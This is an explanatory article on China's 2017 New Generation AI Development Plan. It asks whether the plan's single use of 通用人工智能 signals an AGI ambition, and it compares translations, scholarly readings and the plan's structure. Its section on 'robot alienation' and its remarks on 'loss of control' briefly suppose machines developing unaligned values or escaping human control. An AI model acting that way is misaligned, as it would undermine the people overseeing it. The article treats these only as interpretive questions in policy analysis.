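# General and strong AI in China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

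## The 2017 plan and the question asked of it

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) is a 2017 policy document in which China's State Council, the central government, set out how the country should become a world leader in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. It is No. 35 in the 2017 Guofa series, which the State Council issues in its own name. The covering notice is dated 8 July 2017, and the government released the text on 20 July. The notice goes to all provincial-level governments and all ministries, commissions and agencies directly under the State Council, with a one-line instruction to implement the plan conscientiously. China Justice Observer (2017), an English-language database of Chinese law, lists *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* as valid government policy with nationwide scope.

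Writers outside China often cite the plan as proof that Beijing has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2017. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The plan uses the Chinese term that can mean AGI once, in a list of research topics. The dispute is over whether such wording reflects the expectations of Xi Jinping and the other members of the Communist Party's Politburo or those of the scientists who advised on the text.

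The plan has six parts. In the first, on the strategic situation, the State Council describes AI as a focus of international competition, a new engine of growth and a help in governing an ageing society. It says China is second in the world in scientific papers and invention patents but short of original results, high-end chips and top talent. The second part, on overall requirements, sets out the guiding ideology, four principles and the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The third part, by far the longest, lists the tasks, which run from basic research through "smart" industry and public services to military uses, infrastructure and a new national research programme, the "New Generation AI" Major Project. The fourth and fifth parts are shorter and cover resources (money, research bases, foreign partners) and safeguards (laws, ethics, standards, safety supervision, retraining for workers). The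 sixth part assigns responsibility for carrying out the plan.

How far a phrase commits the government depends on where it appears in the plan. The first two parts give reasons and goals. The third contains boxes of research topics, many of which only a specialist could explain, and a line in a box is a far weaker commitment than a line among the goals. Officials also presented the "new generation" of the title in practical terms. *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report by the state news agency Xinhua two days after the release, quotes Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology. He explained the term by reference to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data), the joining of several disciplines, and collaboration between people and machines.

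### How a State Council plan works

According to the plan's opening lines in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council drew it up to meet the requirements of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council itself. Top leaders commission and approve plans of this kind, while ministries and the experts they consult write them. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on this one.

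The four translators of the English version published a commentary on the same day, 1 August 2017, titled *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). It remains one of the best guides to what kind of document the plan is. In it, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The top glass is the "dominant contradiction", Party theory's term for the basic tension of a historical period. In 2017 that was the gap between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. Smaller problems spill down from it, layer by layer, and officials must solve all of them before the country can move to the next stage. In this account, AI is a remedy for problems officials had already identified, such as the cost of health care in an ageing population or traffic in the big cities. Planning of this kind could produce a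 national AI strategy even if nobody in the leadership had thought about human-level machines.

Creemers also denied that the plan was a "moonshot". The Moon programme had one clear objective, to land a person there and bring them back, whereas the plan looked to him like a wish list with little on how to achieve it beyond spending money. He added that several sections, phrases and terms were there to soothe a bureaucracy that needs consensus, not to affect policy. He gave no examples, so his remark doesn't show which phrases these were, but it is a reason to give less weight to any single mention. He was equally firm that nobody should dismiss the plan, because drafting it took real political capital and he expected considerable resources to follow.

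Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School argued that the ambitions driving the agenda were those of the science ministry, which was losing influence and had tied AI to virtually every other major science programme. A ministry in that position benefits from a long and varied list of research topics, whether or not the Politburo expects anything from each of them.

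Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, took the research agenda more seriously. She saw extensive, detailed plans with significant funding, and a particular interest in potentially paradigm-changing work on advanced machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and machine learning on quantum computers. Her reading is the closest to the later claims about AGI, yet neither she nor her co-authors mentioned AGI. Policy circles discussed AGI less then, so the omission is weak evidence of what the Chinese term meant, but it does show that four specialists who had just translated the whole plan did not see general AI as one of its main messages.

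The sixth part of the plan covers its implementation. A leading small group for science and technology reform, a committee of senior officials that coordinates across ministries, takes overall charge. A new office inside the science ministry handles daily work, an advisory committee of experts studies long-range questions, and the responsible agencies write annual plans and undergo annual and mid-term reviews. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, describe the first months of this work. Xi handed oversight within the Politburo to Liu Yandong, who held the science portfolio, had little background in technology and relied on the science agencies for detailed policy. The new office brought in 15 other agencies. The advisory committee, under the engineer Pan Yunhe, had 27 members, most of them academicians and five of them from companies. This arrangement gave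 scientists considerable room to choose technical language that no one above them would examine closely.

Other bodies then wrote their own plans. The industry ministry issued one for 2018–2020, which gave more immediate guidance and some measurable targets, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Shanghai published its version in November 2017, and a development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for talent and innovation. When China's Ministry of Education (2018) issued *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划*, its action plan for AI in universities, it named the State Council document as the reason and copied that document's first sentence word for word. Lower-level documents are supposed to repeat central ones in this way, so a phrase that appears in ten of them may have had one author, and the repetition is poor evidence of how widely the idea was believed.

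A plan also does not guarantee results. Triolo and Goodrich recalled that earlier national drives for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 appeared to peter out. They also stressed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been investing in AI well before July 2017, so the government was joining a trend already under way. Chinese firms' spending on AI after 2017 is therefore weak evidence of what the plan's drafters wanted.

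### Narrow, general-purpose, general and strong AI

Four terms recur in the argument, and much of the confusion comes from using one in place of another. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. Taipei Times (2025) gives two examples, IBM's chess program Deep Blue and Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; each far exceeds human ability at a single task.

General-purpose AI can be used for many tasks, but it doesn't have to match a person's abilities. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the obvious example, since one system can translate, summarise and write code. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* judges general-purpose AI by its breadth of use, as with electricity or the printing press, and AGI by whether it matches human cognition. Both were still aspirations in 2017, so a scientist who asked the state to fund general-purpose AI was already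 asking for something ambitious.

IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* defines AGI as the goal of a machine that can handle arbitrary tasks and domains, including unfamiliar ones, without retraining for each. Most definitions compare the machine with people. In Kuo's interview *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, for example, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe an agent that can learn any intellectual task a human can.

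In Chinese policy writing, "strong AI" (强人工智能) usually means AI with human-level general ability, whether or not it is conscious. In Western philosophy, where John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980, it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, as a CSET translator notes, and readers can tell which is meant only from context.

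### The competing readings

The fullest case for an AGI ambition going back to 2017 is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It argues that the plan made general intelligence a research horizon, and that AGI then moved step by step from an implicit objective to an explicit goal. The article's case for the first step is shaky, because it cites the plan's one phrase on general AI as proof but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

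CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that the plan's aim of a "first-mover advantage" implies a lead that keeps widening, because AI should become able to produce better versions of itself. However, the plan's opening paragraph uses the phrase alongside the aims of building an innovative country and a world power in science, and does not mention machines that improve themselves. A third version appears in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate in which the believer in a Chinese race to AGI cites the 2017 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. That goal is about leading in AI, and it amounts to a goal of AGI only if one already assumes that the field is heading towards AGI.

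On the other side, Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, counts one passing mention and argues that Beijing treats AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet. His strongest evidence is that Beijing has been cautious about importing American chips, has not centrally seized computing power, and has officially supported open-source models. This evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it bears on 2017 only by inference. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, holds that one could safely read the Chinese term as general-purpose AI in 2017 but can no longer do so in 2026, after its return in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, likewise wrote in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* that the new plan was the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which implies that the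 2017 phrase did not count as a mention of AGI.

Both camps tend to assume that either the leaders expected AGI or their advisers supplied stock phrases. There are at least two other possible explanations, and each predicts something different. Some advisers may have been serious about human-level AI while the leaders merely approved a long text that mentioned it. And the leaders may have thought AI decisive for growth and national power without having AGI in mind.

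| If this is true | The plan should look like this | And outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders expected general AI | It appears in the opening assessment or the goals, with a date | Leaders return to it in speeches, and it draws money of its own |
| Advisers supplied stock wording | It sits in technical lists and has no target | The same phrases occur in earlier expert papers |
| Advisers meant it and leaders approved it | It sits in technical lists, perhaps beside other human-like abilities | Advisers argue for human-level AI under their own names; leaders do not |
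| Leaders thought AI decisive without AGI in mind | The goals concern industry, security and rank among nations | Speeches stress the same things, and money goes largely to applications and weak points such as chips |

Two of these can both be true. Advisers could have hoped for human-level machines while leaders who saw AI as the next industrial revolution signed the text as an industrial plan. Qian describes something similar in 2026, when scientists at state-backed laboratories justified AGI research in the language of official programmes about applying AI. Her evidence shows that this mechanism exists, but not that it was at work in 2017.

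The tests also differ in strength. A dated goal would be strong evidence that the leadership was interested in AGI, because agencies have to report progress against goals. Placement in a technical list is weaker evidence against that interest, since even a sincere AGI programme might begin as one research topic among many. Modest grants could reflect the commitment of either advisers or leaders, because the science ministry controlled most central research funding and could support work on human-like reasoning on its scientists' recommendation. Only a sum out of proportion to the rest, or an order from the Politburo, would suggest that the interest came from the leadership.

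No public text can settle what Xi or his colleagues privately believed. China's State Council marked the notice for open publication, so its drafters knew that foreign governments would read it and could omit or embellish things accordingly. Leaders approve a document as a whole, so their approval does not show how closely they read any one phrase. Chan considers the suspicion that Beijing might be hiding an AGI programme, and answers that officials and state laboratories use the term openly and that a crash effort would show in what the government does with chips and computing power. That is a reasonable argument against a large hidden programme, but it cannot rule out an unspoken expectation. Silence does not prove indifference either. The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on economic uses that China is not serious about AGI.

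Xi was more explicit in 2026, when he spoke publicly of a possible "loss of control" over AI, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech still found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

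## Which passages speak of general or human-level AI

The term 通用人工智能, which can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, occurs once in the plan. It appears in Box 1, a list of basic theories for scientists to study, as the last of five topics under "big data intelligence", the first of the box's eight items. The other four topics are methods that combine data with stored knowledge, computing models built around language and images, deep reasoning and creative AI, and decision-making with incomplete information. The topic reads "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories", followed by "etc." The plan's verb for the whole item is "research" (研究), and it gives no date or measure of success.

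A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a March 2026 thread on the online forum LessWrong, correctly says that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. CSET makes the much stronger claim that the plan "announced" China's intent to create AGI. That seems too strong, because an announcement would normally be easier to find in the text. CSET supports the claim with a survey of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, which can show what researchers worked on afterwards but not what the State Council had announced.

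The term "general AI" is marginal even within big data intelligence, the line of research it belongs to. The main text's passage on big data intelligence, above Box 1, calls for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning and reasoning so that machines can get from data to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions, but it doesn't mention general AI. Neither does the later summary of what the major project should cover, although it names big data intelligence. A better case for human-level ambition has to rest on the several passages that describe such abilities without using the term.

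### What a word search finds

The Chinese text issued by the State Council uses 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") six times. Apart from the topic in Box 1, the word describes computing paradigms for swarm intelligence, a hybrid computing architecture, software that the state wants opened to outside developers, shared standards for military and civilian AI, and high-end chips. Its counterpart 专用 ("special-purpose"), which is part of the Chinese term for narrow AI, occurs once and refers to sensors for robots. The plan therefore has no term for narrow AI and never contrasts it with general AI.

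The plan never uses the term "strong AI" (强人工智能), although a text search for it returns 14 hits. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the search also matches characters that belong to different words. Thirteen of the hits, including one in the heading on military-civilian integration in AI, come from 加强 ("to strengthen") followed directly by 人工智能 ("AI"). The other comes from 增强 ("to strengthen" or "to enhance") before the same word.

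The Chinese term for superintelligence (超级智能) appears once in the plan, in Box 3, which lists platforms to build. It refers there to computing facilities and comes straight after AI supercomputing centres. DigiChina translates the phrase as "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments". The same item includes an online education platform and a system for running nuclear power stations safely.

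A text search can also miss phrases that are in the document. One PDF printout of the version in the State Council's gazette stores the characters 人, 工 and 用 as look-alike symbols, so a search for 通用人工智能 finds nothing, even though the phrase appears in Box 1. Line breaks in the middle of words cause searches to miss other matches.

DigiChina's English translation creates different problems. The translators rendered the Box 1 topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so a search for "AGI" or "general AI" misses it. They used "general" for 共性, which means common to many applications, as in the "key general technologies" of the third part. Their most consequential mistake is in the opening assessment, where they wrote "human-like intelligence that awaits action". The Chinese term is 类脑智能, brain-inspired intelligence, which the drafters thought was ready to take off. The opening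 assessment is where the plan should show any belief in human-level AI at the top of government, so English readers will think they have found evidence of that belief.

### The opening assessment and the goals

The plan never says that AI is moving from narrow to general. The natural place to say so would have been the first paragraph of the opening assessment, which describes AI's "new stage". That paragraph gives five features of the stage: deep learning, cross-domain integration, human-machine collaboration, swarm intelligence and autonomous control. It then covers the areas where work was concentrating, such as learning from big data and autonomous systems, followed by brain-inspired intelligence and the trend towards chips and platforms. The only transition it describes is that of the economy and society, from digital and networked to "intelligent". Wang Zhigang's account of the new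 generation, as Xinhua reported it, follows this list closely.

A later paragraph in the same part comes a little closer to general AI. The plan lists adaptive autonomous learning, intuitive perception, comprehensive reasoning, hybrid intelligence and swarm intelligence among the fields where China had begun to gain the ability to leap ahead. Several of these are human-like faculties, but they appear as separate strengths alongside speech recognition and industrial robots, and nothing suggests that they were meant to be combined in one system.

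The plan contains no definition of new-generation AI that includes general AI models and AI with strong generalization, although the Jamestown Foundation article says the plan "defines" it that way. The article joins phrases from two different research lines in a single sentence. One comes from the big data item in Box 1 and the other from a paragraph on advanced machine learning. Neither appears in the passage on the new stage, which is the closest the plan comes to a definition.

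The first of the four principles in the plan's second part calls for "transformational and disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools, and systems". This is broad enough to cover AGI, but also a new kind of chip. The dated goals are more specific and name research fields and industry sizes. AI that can learn autonomously is due for a major breakthrough by 2025, and brain-inspired and hybrid intelligence are among the fields due for one by 2030. None of the goals is defined by comparing a machine with a person, so China could meet them all by 2030 without building, or trying to build, anything with human-level general ability.

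### Human-level and superhuman abilities in the research tasks

The passages that come closest in substance are nearly all in the third part, on tasks. The table lists all the passages in the order of the plan's parts, with the main text before the boxes.

| Passage | Place in the plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired intelligence ready to take off | Part 1, paragraph on the new stage | Observation about the field |
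| Breakthroughs in brain-inspired and hybrid intelligence | Part 2, goals for 2030 | Dated goal, with no level of ability |
| Research that may change AI's paradigm | Part 3, main text on basic theory | Direction for long-range research |
| Superhuman perception | Part 3, main text on applied theory; similar topic in Box 1, item 2 | Undated research aim |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence that approaches or exceeds human level | Part 3, main text on applied theory | Undated research aim |
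| AI with strong generalization | Part 3, main text on frontier theory | Undated research aim |
| Brain-inspired systems with "intelligence growth" and common sense | Part 3, main text on chips | Undated research aim |
| Language understanding and generation across many domains | Part 3, main text on language technology | Undated research aim |
| General AI models and theories | Part 3, Box 1, item 1, last topic | Research topic |
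| Robot alienation | Part 5, section on laws and ethics | Risk to study |

The most ambitious passage in the plan is on hybrid-augmented intelligence, which means systems that either combine people and machines or have human-like reasoning built in. The plan calls for advances in intuitive reasoning, causal models, memory and shared understanding between people and machines, leading to hybrid-augmented intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" (接近或超过人类智能水平; DigiChina's translation, which has "reflection" instead of "thinking"). Learning and thinking are among the broadest abilities. The verb is also stronger than the one in Box 1, because researchers were to "realize" (实现) this intelligence, not just study it.

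How much it shows depends first on what was meant to reach the human level. If the system includes a person, exceeding human ability is a modest ambition, because a doctor with a good diagnostic program may already do better than a doctor without one. Box 1 partly supports this reading, since its item on hybrid intelligence begins with systems that keep a "human in the loop". But the same item also covers intuitive reasoning by machines and models of associative memory, which are attempts to put human-like thought into the machine itself, so this reading cannot explain the whole passage.

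Hannas and Chang translate the Chinese word for "hybrid" (混合) as a "merger" of human and artificial intelligence, which sounds more radical than the word's ordinary sense of mixing. Their choice has some basis, since one topic in the box concerns coordination between brains and machines. The platforms the drafters wanted for hybrid intelligence are far more practical. Besides computing centres, they include driving systems shared by person and machine, online teaching, risk assessment for industry and the nuclear safety system in Box 3.

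The human-level passage appears in the basic theory section, in a paragraph on theory with clear applications. The next paragraph covers frontier research that might change the whole field. The item in Box 1, the description of the major project and the goals all mention hybrid intelligence by name, but they omit the wording about human level. Agencies would have had to report on hybrid intelligence as a field, but not on whether anything had come near human thinking.

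Even so, this sentence is better evidence of an interest in human-level AI than the phrase most people cite. It is in the main text, it states an outcome, and the plan could have funded shared driving without the words "approach or exceed". The sentence fits well with the possibility that some advisers were serious about human-level machines and that leaders approved their text. But it would also fit a drafter describing a favourite field in the most ambitious terms available, and we can't tell which is right from the sentence alone.

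The same paragraph mentions superhuman perception (超人感知), but a system that outperforms people only at perception is narrow AI. The surrounding text is about low-cost, low-energy sensing, hearing speech in natural surroundings, and taking in large, fast-changing scenes. Box 1 refers to perception beyond human vision, but thermal cameras already detect things people cannot see.

The Jamestown Foundation article takes "strong generalization" as proof that "generalizable intelligence" was a core research target. In machine learning, a system generalizes if it performs well on data that was not used to train it. A program trained on X-rays from one hospital that also works on images from another generalizes well, even if it can do nothing else. The plan puts "strong generalization" next to high interpretability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results. Deep learning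 was known to be weak in both. AGI would certainly need strong generalization, so the aim is compatible with a pursuit of AGI, but someone who wanted more reliable narrow systems would ask for it too.

The plan's section on basic theory twice mentions research that might change AI's paradigm, and names advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing as the candidates. It does not describe the new paradigm, but the text on platforms gives knowledge-based reasoning, probability and statistics, and deep learning as examples of AI paradigms. A paradigm in this sense is a family of methods, so a change of paradigm would be a move to whatever came after deep learning. China had caught up late on deep learning and would have had good reason to want an early start on its successor, whether or not that led to general AI.

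The phrase "intelligence growth" (智能增长) occurs in the text on chips, which calls for brain-inspired systems that understand information from several senses, reason with common sense and grow in intelligence. The plan does not explain the phrase, but it probably means that a system goes on learning once it is in use, since the preceding words ask for brain-inspired networks and hardware capable of autonomous learning. A reader who already has self-improving AI in mind could mistake it for an early reference to machines that make themselves smarter without limit. Of all the abilities in the technology section, common-sense reasoning would have brought AI closest to general competence, because people rely on it in almost everything they do and machines in 2017 were notoriously bad at it. Yet the corresponding item in Box 2 lists processors, sensors and operating systems, and leaves out both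 common sense and growth.

Another passage, on language technology, gets little attention in the dispute. The drafters asked for machines that understand and generate natural language in many styles, languages and domains. Today's chatbots do roughly this, so in hindsight it is the plan's most accurate description of general-purpose AI. The drafters probably saw it as progress in a single technology, since the items in Box 2 are about short texts, translingual text mining and dialogue systems. Breadth appears here as an ordinary engineering aim, with no mention of general AI and no comparison with people.

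### Robot alienation and the other risks

The remaining passage, in the first section of the fifth part, on laws and ethics, calls for research into major problems that all countries share, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The term "robot alienation" (机器人异化) is obscure in Chinese too. In a LessWrong discussion of the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, a reader of Chinese explained that 异化 literally combines "different" or "abnormal" with "transform", and that in China it usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. The commenter guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien or unaligned values. Another participant passed on a suggestion that the term meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

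The reading about jobs is the weaker of the two. The drafters discussed unemployment openly elsewhere in the same part, including a whole section on retraining, so they had no need for a cryptic phrase. The Chinese wording also more naturally describes something that happens to the robots, and the phrase appears next to a mention of safety supervision. If the commenter's guess is right, somebody involved in the drafting had thought about machines acting against their purpose. That person need not have expected human-level AI, since even a fairly simple robot can behave in ways its makers did not want. The commenter found few uses of the phrase online outside the plan, which suggests it was not a stock expression, although a web search is a poor guide to what Chinese specialists were writing.

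The same commenter noticed that the English translators chose "security" throughout the section on supervising AI, although the Chinese word means both "safety" and "security". This makes the section seem more about national defence than it is. In the commenter's translation, the section calls for safety certification and for tests of how complex, uncertain and interpretable AI systems are.

In its section on laws, the plan also calls for clarifying the "legal subject" of AI and the rights, obligations and responsibilities that go with it. This probably refers to which person or company is responsible for what an AI system does, since the clause directly follows a call for traceability and accountability, and the sentence opens with civil and criminal liability. A less likely reading is that the plan was preparing for machines with legal personhood.

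The plan's main statements about risk deal with more immediate concerns than human-level AI. The opening assessment lists changes in employment, strains on law and social ethics, breaches of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It then asks that AI remain "safe, reliable, and controllable". That phrase could be read to include preventing machines from escaping human control, but the list before it does not mention that danger. The section on supervision calls for attention to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

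## What the Chinese term for general AI meant

The claim that the 2017 plan aimed at AGI depends heavily on one topic in Box 1, and therefore on what the topic's author meant by *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and 通用 means "usable for many purposes". The drafters also applied 通用 to chips and shared standards, where nobody would take it as a comparison with people. Read the same way, the whole term would simply mean AI with many uses. But it is also the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", so a specialist who knows the English literature may well mean AGI by it.

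### Where the term came from

Hannas and Chang, in their interview with Kuo, trace the English and Chinese terms to two colleagues. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term, literally "general artificial intelligence", for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI".

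The English term "artificial general intelligence" adds "artificial" to "general intelligence", a phrase psychologists used of people long before anyone tried to build it into a computer. The Chinese term instead adds "general" to "artificial intelligence" to say what kind of AI it is. CSET argued in 2022 that the Chinese order removes the built-in reference to human beings and leaves a plainer idea, AI that works across many domains. Some Chinese writers copy the English order by writing 人工通用智能, but CSET found this far less common and thought it was a coinage probably inspired by "AGI".

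The argument from word order is weak by itself. People use established terms without analyzing their parts, and if Wang coined the Chinese term for Goertzel's concept, its form does not give it a different meaning. Wang's definition of intelligence is a better reason to doubt that the term implied human-level ability, because it does not use humans as the standard. CSET quotes his definition, which is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

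There is little evidence of how Chinese engineers used the term around 2016 and 2017. CSET gives an example from 2017, when a national engineering laboratory for deep learning, led by the search company Baidu, announced that it intended to "build a research platform for general AI". The laboratory also worked on computer vision, biometric identification and human-machine interfaces. This is consistent with "general" meaning that the platform would serve many applications, though Baidu may also have chosen the phrase because it sounded ambitious. The example at least shows that a state-backed laboratory doing ordinary AI work used the term in the year of the plan.

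### One phrase in three translations

The topic in Box 1 is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which breaks down into "data-driven", "general", "artificial intelligence", and "mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's translators used "common" for "general" and "data" for "mathematical". The second is an easy slip, because the Chinese words for mathematics (数学) and data (数据) share their first character, but it leaves English readers with "AI data models", which sounds related to databases.

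Another English version, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), is the work of a scholar, a research assistant and an intern. Its English is rougher, but it is closer to the Chinese here. The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology, translated the text issued by China's State Council into Japanese and used 汎用人工知能, the usual Japanese term for AGI. This term has the same double meaning as the Chinese one. The differences among the three versions support the Japanese translators' advice to consult the original before quoting the plan or basing an important decision on it.

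| Passage | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | Japanese version, put into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic in Box 1 | "data-driven common AI data models and theories" | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory" | Data-driven general (or general-purpose) AI mathematical models and theories |
| Opening assessment | "human-like intelligence that awaits action" | "brain intelligence" | Brain-type intelligence, fully prepared and waiting for its chance |
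| Aim for advanced machine learning | "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities" | "strong ability of artificial intelligence high interpretability" | High interpretability and generalization |
| Aim for perception | "superhuman sensing" | "superman perception" | Perception beyond the human brain |

The Foundation's translators dropped "generalization", so anyone relying on their text would miss one of the two phrases that the Jamestown Foundation article quotes as proof of an AGI target. That phrase also looks more closely linked to "general AI" in English than in Chinese, where "generalization" is 泛化 and shares no character with 通用 ("general").

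DigiChina's most serious mistake is translating the term for brain-inspired intelligence as "human-like" in the opening assessment. The mistake is easy to spot beside the other two versions, which both keep "brain" in the term. "Human-like" describes a result, whereas "brain-inspired" describes only a method, and a chip modelled on nerve cells may do nothing more than recognise shapes in a camera. DigiChina translated the same Chinese term correctly in the goals for 2030 and in Box 1, so an English reader will think the plan treats human-like and brain-inspired intelligence as separate things. When DigiChina republished the translation in October 2018, the editors changed the plan's title but did not correct this mistake.

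"Common AI data models" is a poor translation, but it points to a real ambiguity in the grammar. The Chinese phrase is a string of nouns, and "general" could modify either "artificial intelligence" or "mathematical models". If it modifies the models, the phrase refers to mathematics that many kinds of AI could share, and not to general AI in any sense. That reading would fit the drafters' aim, elsewhere, of a unified computing framework for knowledge-based reasoning, statistics and deep learning.

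In the big data item, "mathematical models of general AI" is a more natural reading than "general mathematical models for AI", judging by the word order of a nearby item. In that item, on general computing paradigms for swarm intelligence, the drafters named the field first and put 通用 ("general") directly before "computing". On the same pattern, general mathematical models for AI would be 人工智能通用数学模型. In the big data item, they instead put 通用 before "artificial intelligence", which forms the established term for general AI. The comparison is not conclusive, because different people may have written the two items.

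### Whether the Chinese and English terms mean the same

Hannas and Chang gave the fullest argument for the AGI reading in their interview with Kuo. They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They acknowledged major differences between Chinese and Western approaches to AI, but said the goal is the same and nobody should dwell on "psycholinguistic nuances". If they are right, a scientist who wrote 通用人工智能 in 2017 probably had the same idea in mind as Goertzel and Wang.

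This is serious evidence, since few people outside China have read so much of the material. But Hannas and Chang do not say how many of the documents date from 2017 or earlier. A bracketed "AGI" also shows which English label a writer chose, but English speakers use that label loosely too. A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that the words "artificial general intelligence" do not themselves require a machine that beats people at every mental task.

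The two researchers had written something different in the 2022 CSET report, for which they and their co-authors examined hundreds of Chinese documents. They concluded that the term meant a search for "more broadly capable artificial intelligence" and did not necessarily imply everything that "AGI" suggests outside China. They thought that the English term had lost its usefulness and said they would write "general AI" instead. They then returned to their earlier vocabulary. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes "general artificial intelligence" as China's state-sponsored goal, and Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, write of state-funded institutes exploring "alternative approaches to AGI".

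Chinese usage may have changed between the 2022 report and the interview, as ChatGPT made "AGI" a familiar abbreviation. In that case, both statements could have been accurate when they were made, and the earlier one would be the better guide to 2017. The researchers may also have come to care less about a distinction they once thought important. Either way, the interview does not invalidate the report's findings.

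People who favour the general-purpose reading often cite a January 2025 translator's note to the English text of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with the scientist who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The translator says that either English rendering is possible but chooses "general purpose AI", because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. The translator refers readers to the opening pages of the 2022 CSET report for a fuller discussion. The note is therefore not independent support for the report, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from one group of researchers.

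The note also conflates human-level ability with human-like thinking, which CSET's 2022 report kept separate. A machine can match people's abilities without thinking as they do. CSET objected to the assumption that general AI must resemble the human mind, but allowed that such AI might equal human intelligence, fall short of it, or exceed it "in some or all domains". According to CSET, the Chinese term does not imply likeness to the human mind, but a Chinese writer might still use it to mean AI with human-level ability. The report therefore does not show that the term is a modest one.

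In June 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the more limited point that the term could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. He was arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top. He and Kristy Loke repeated that argument in The Wire China that September, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that the top leaders had not made it a national target. Their argument rests on policy and spending, so it would hold even if every Chinese use of the term meant AGI. The ambiguity weakens only one kind of evidence against it, counts of how often the term appears in official documents.

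The same LessWrong thread discusses the bluntest statement of the general-purpose reading, an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan set a goal of building AGI. A commenter who linked to it found its argument compelling and summarised it as a case for translating the phrase as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Later in the discussion, that line of comment became more cautious, saying that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous", that the article itself left room for something like AGI, and that the meaning depended heavily on context. The title is easier to defend than the translation, because the plan's goals do not include the term, whatever it means.

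### Telling the two meanings apart

The term alone doesn't show what a writer meant by it, so readers have to look at the context. It helps to check whether the writer adds "AGI" in English, contrasts the term with narrow AI or mentions human ability, and what the neighbouring items are about.

The letters "AGI" help show what a writer means when they come with a statement of how far the writer expects AI to go. The Jamestown Foundation article quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who used the English abbreviation in a Chinese sentence to say that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He clearly meant more than software with many uses. The 2017 phrase has no English abbreviation beside it, but this is only slight evidence against the AGI reading, because formal Chinese government documents seldom include English abbreviations that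 a scientist would readily add in a paper.

A contrast with narrow AI shows that the writer is thinking about breadth, but not how capable the broad system has to be. In June 2025, for example, China's industry ministry called for coordinated work on "general large models and industry-specific large models", both of which companies already sell. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, also contrasted general with specialised AI when it explained the Politburo's use of the term in 2023. The 2017 plan has no such contrast, so looking for one doesn't help determine what the plan meant by general AI.

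Human ability is the most telling of the four. Song-Chun Zhu, in the interview by Yuan, requires general AI to complete unlimited tasks, find its own tasks in a given situation, and act on its own values instead of being driven passively by data. He has also proposed a test for it modelled on the developmental tests doctors give infants. His concept is much closer to AGI than to general-purpose AI, even though the translator's note is attached to this interview. The topic in Box 1 contains nothing comparable. By Zhu's standard, "data-driven general AI" is close to a contradiction, so whoever wrote the phrase was probably not working from an idea like his. The plan does mention approaching or exceeding human intelligence, but in connection with hybrid-augmented intelligence, and reading that ambition into the Box 1 topic would assume what the term meant there.

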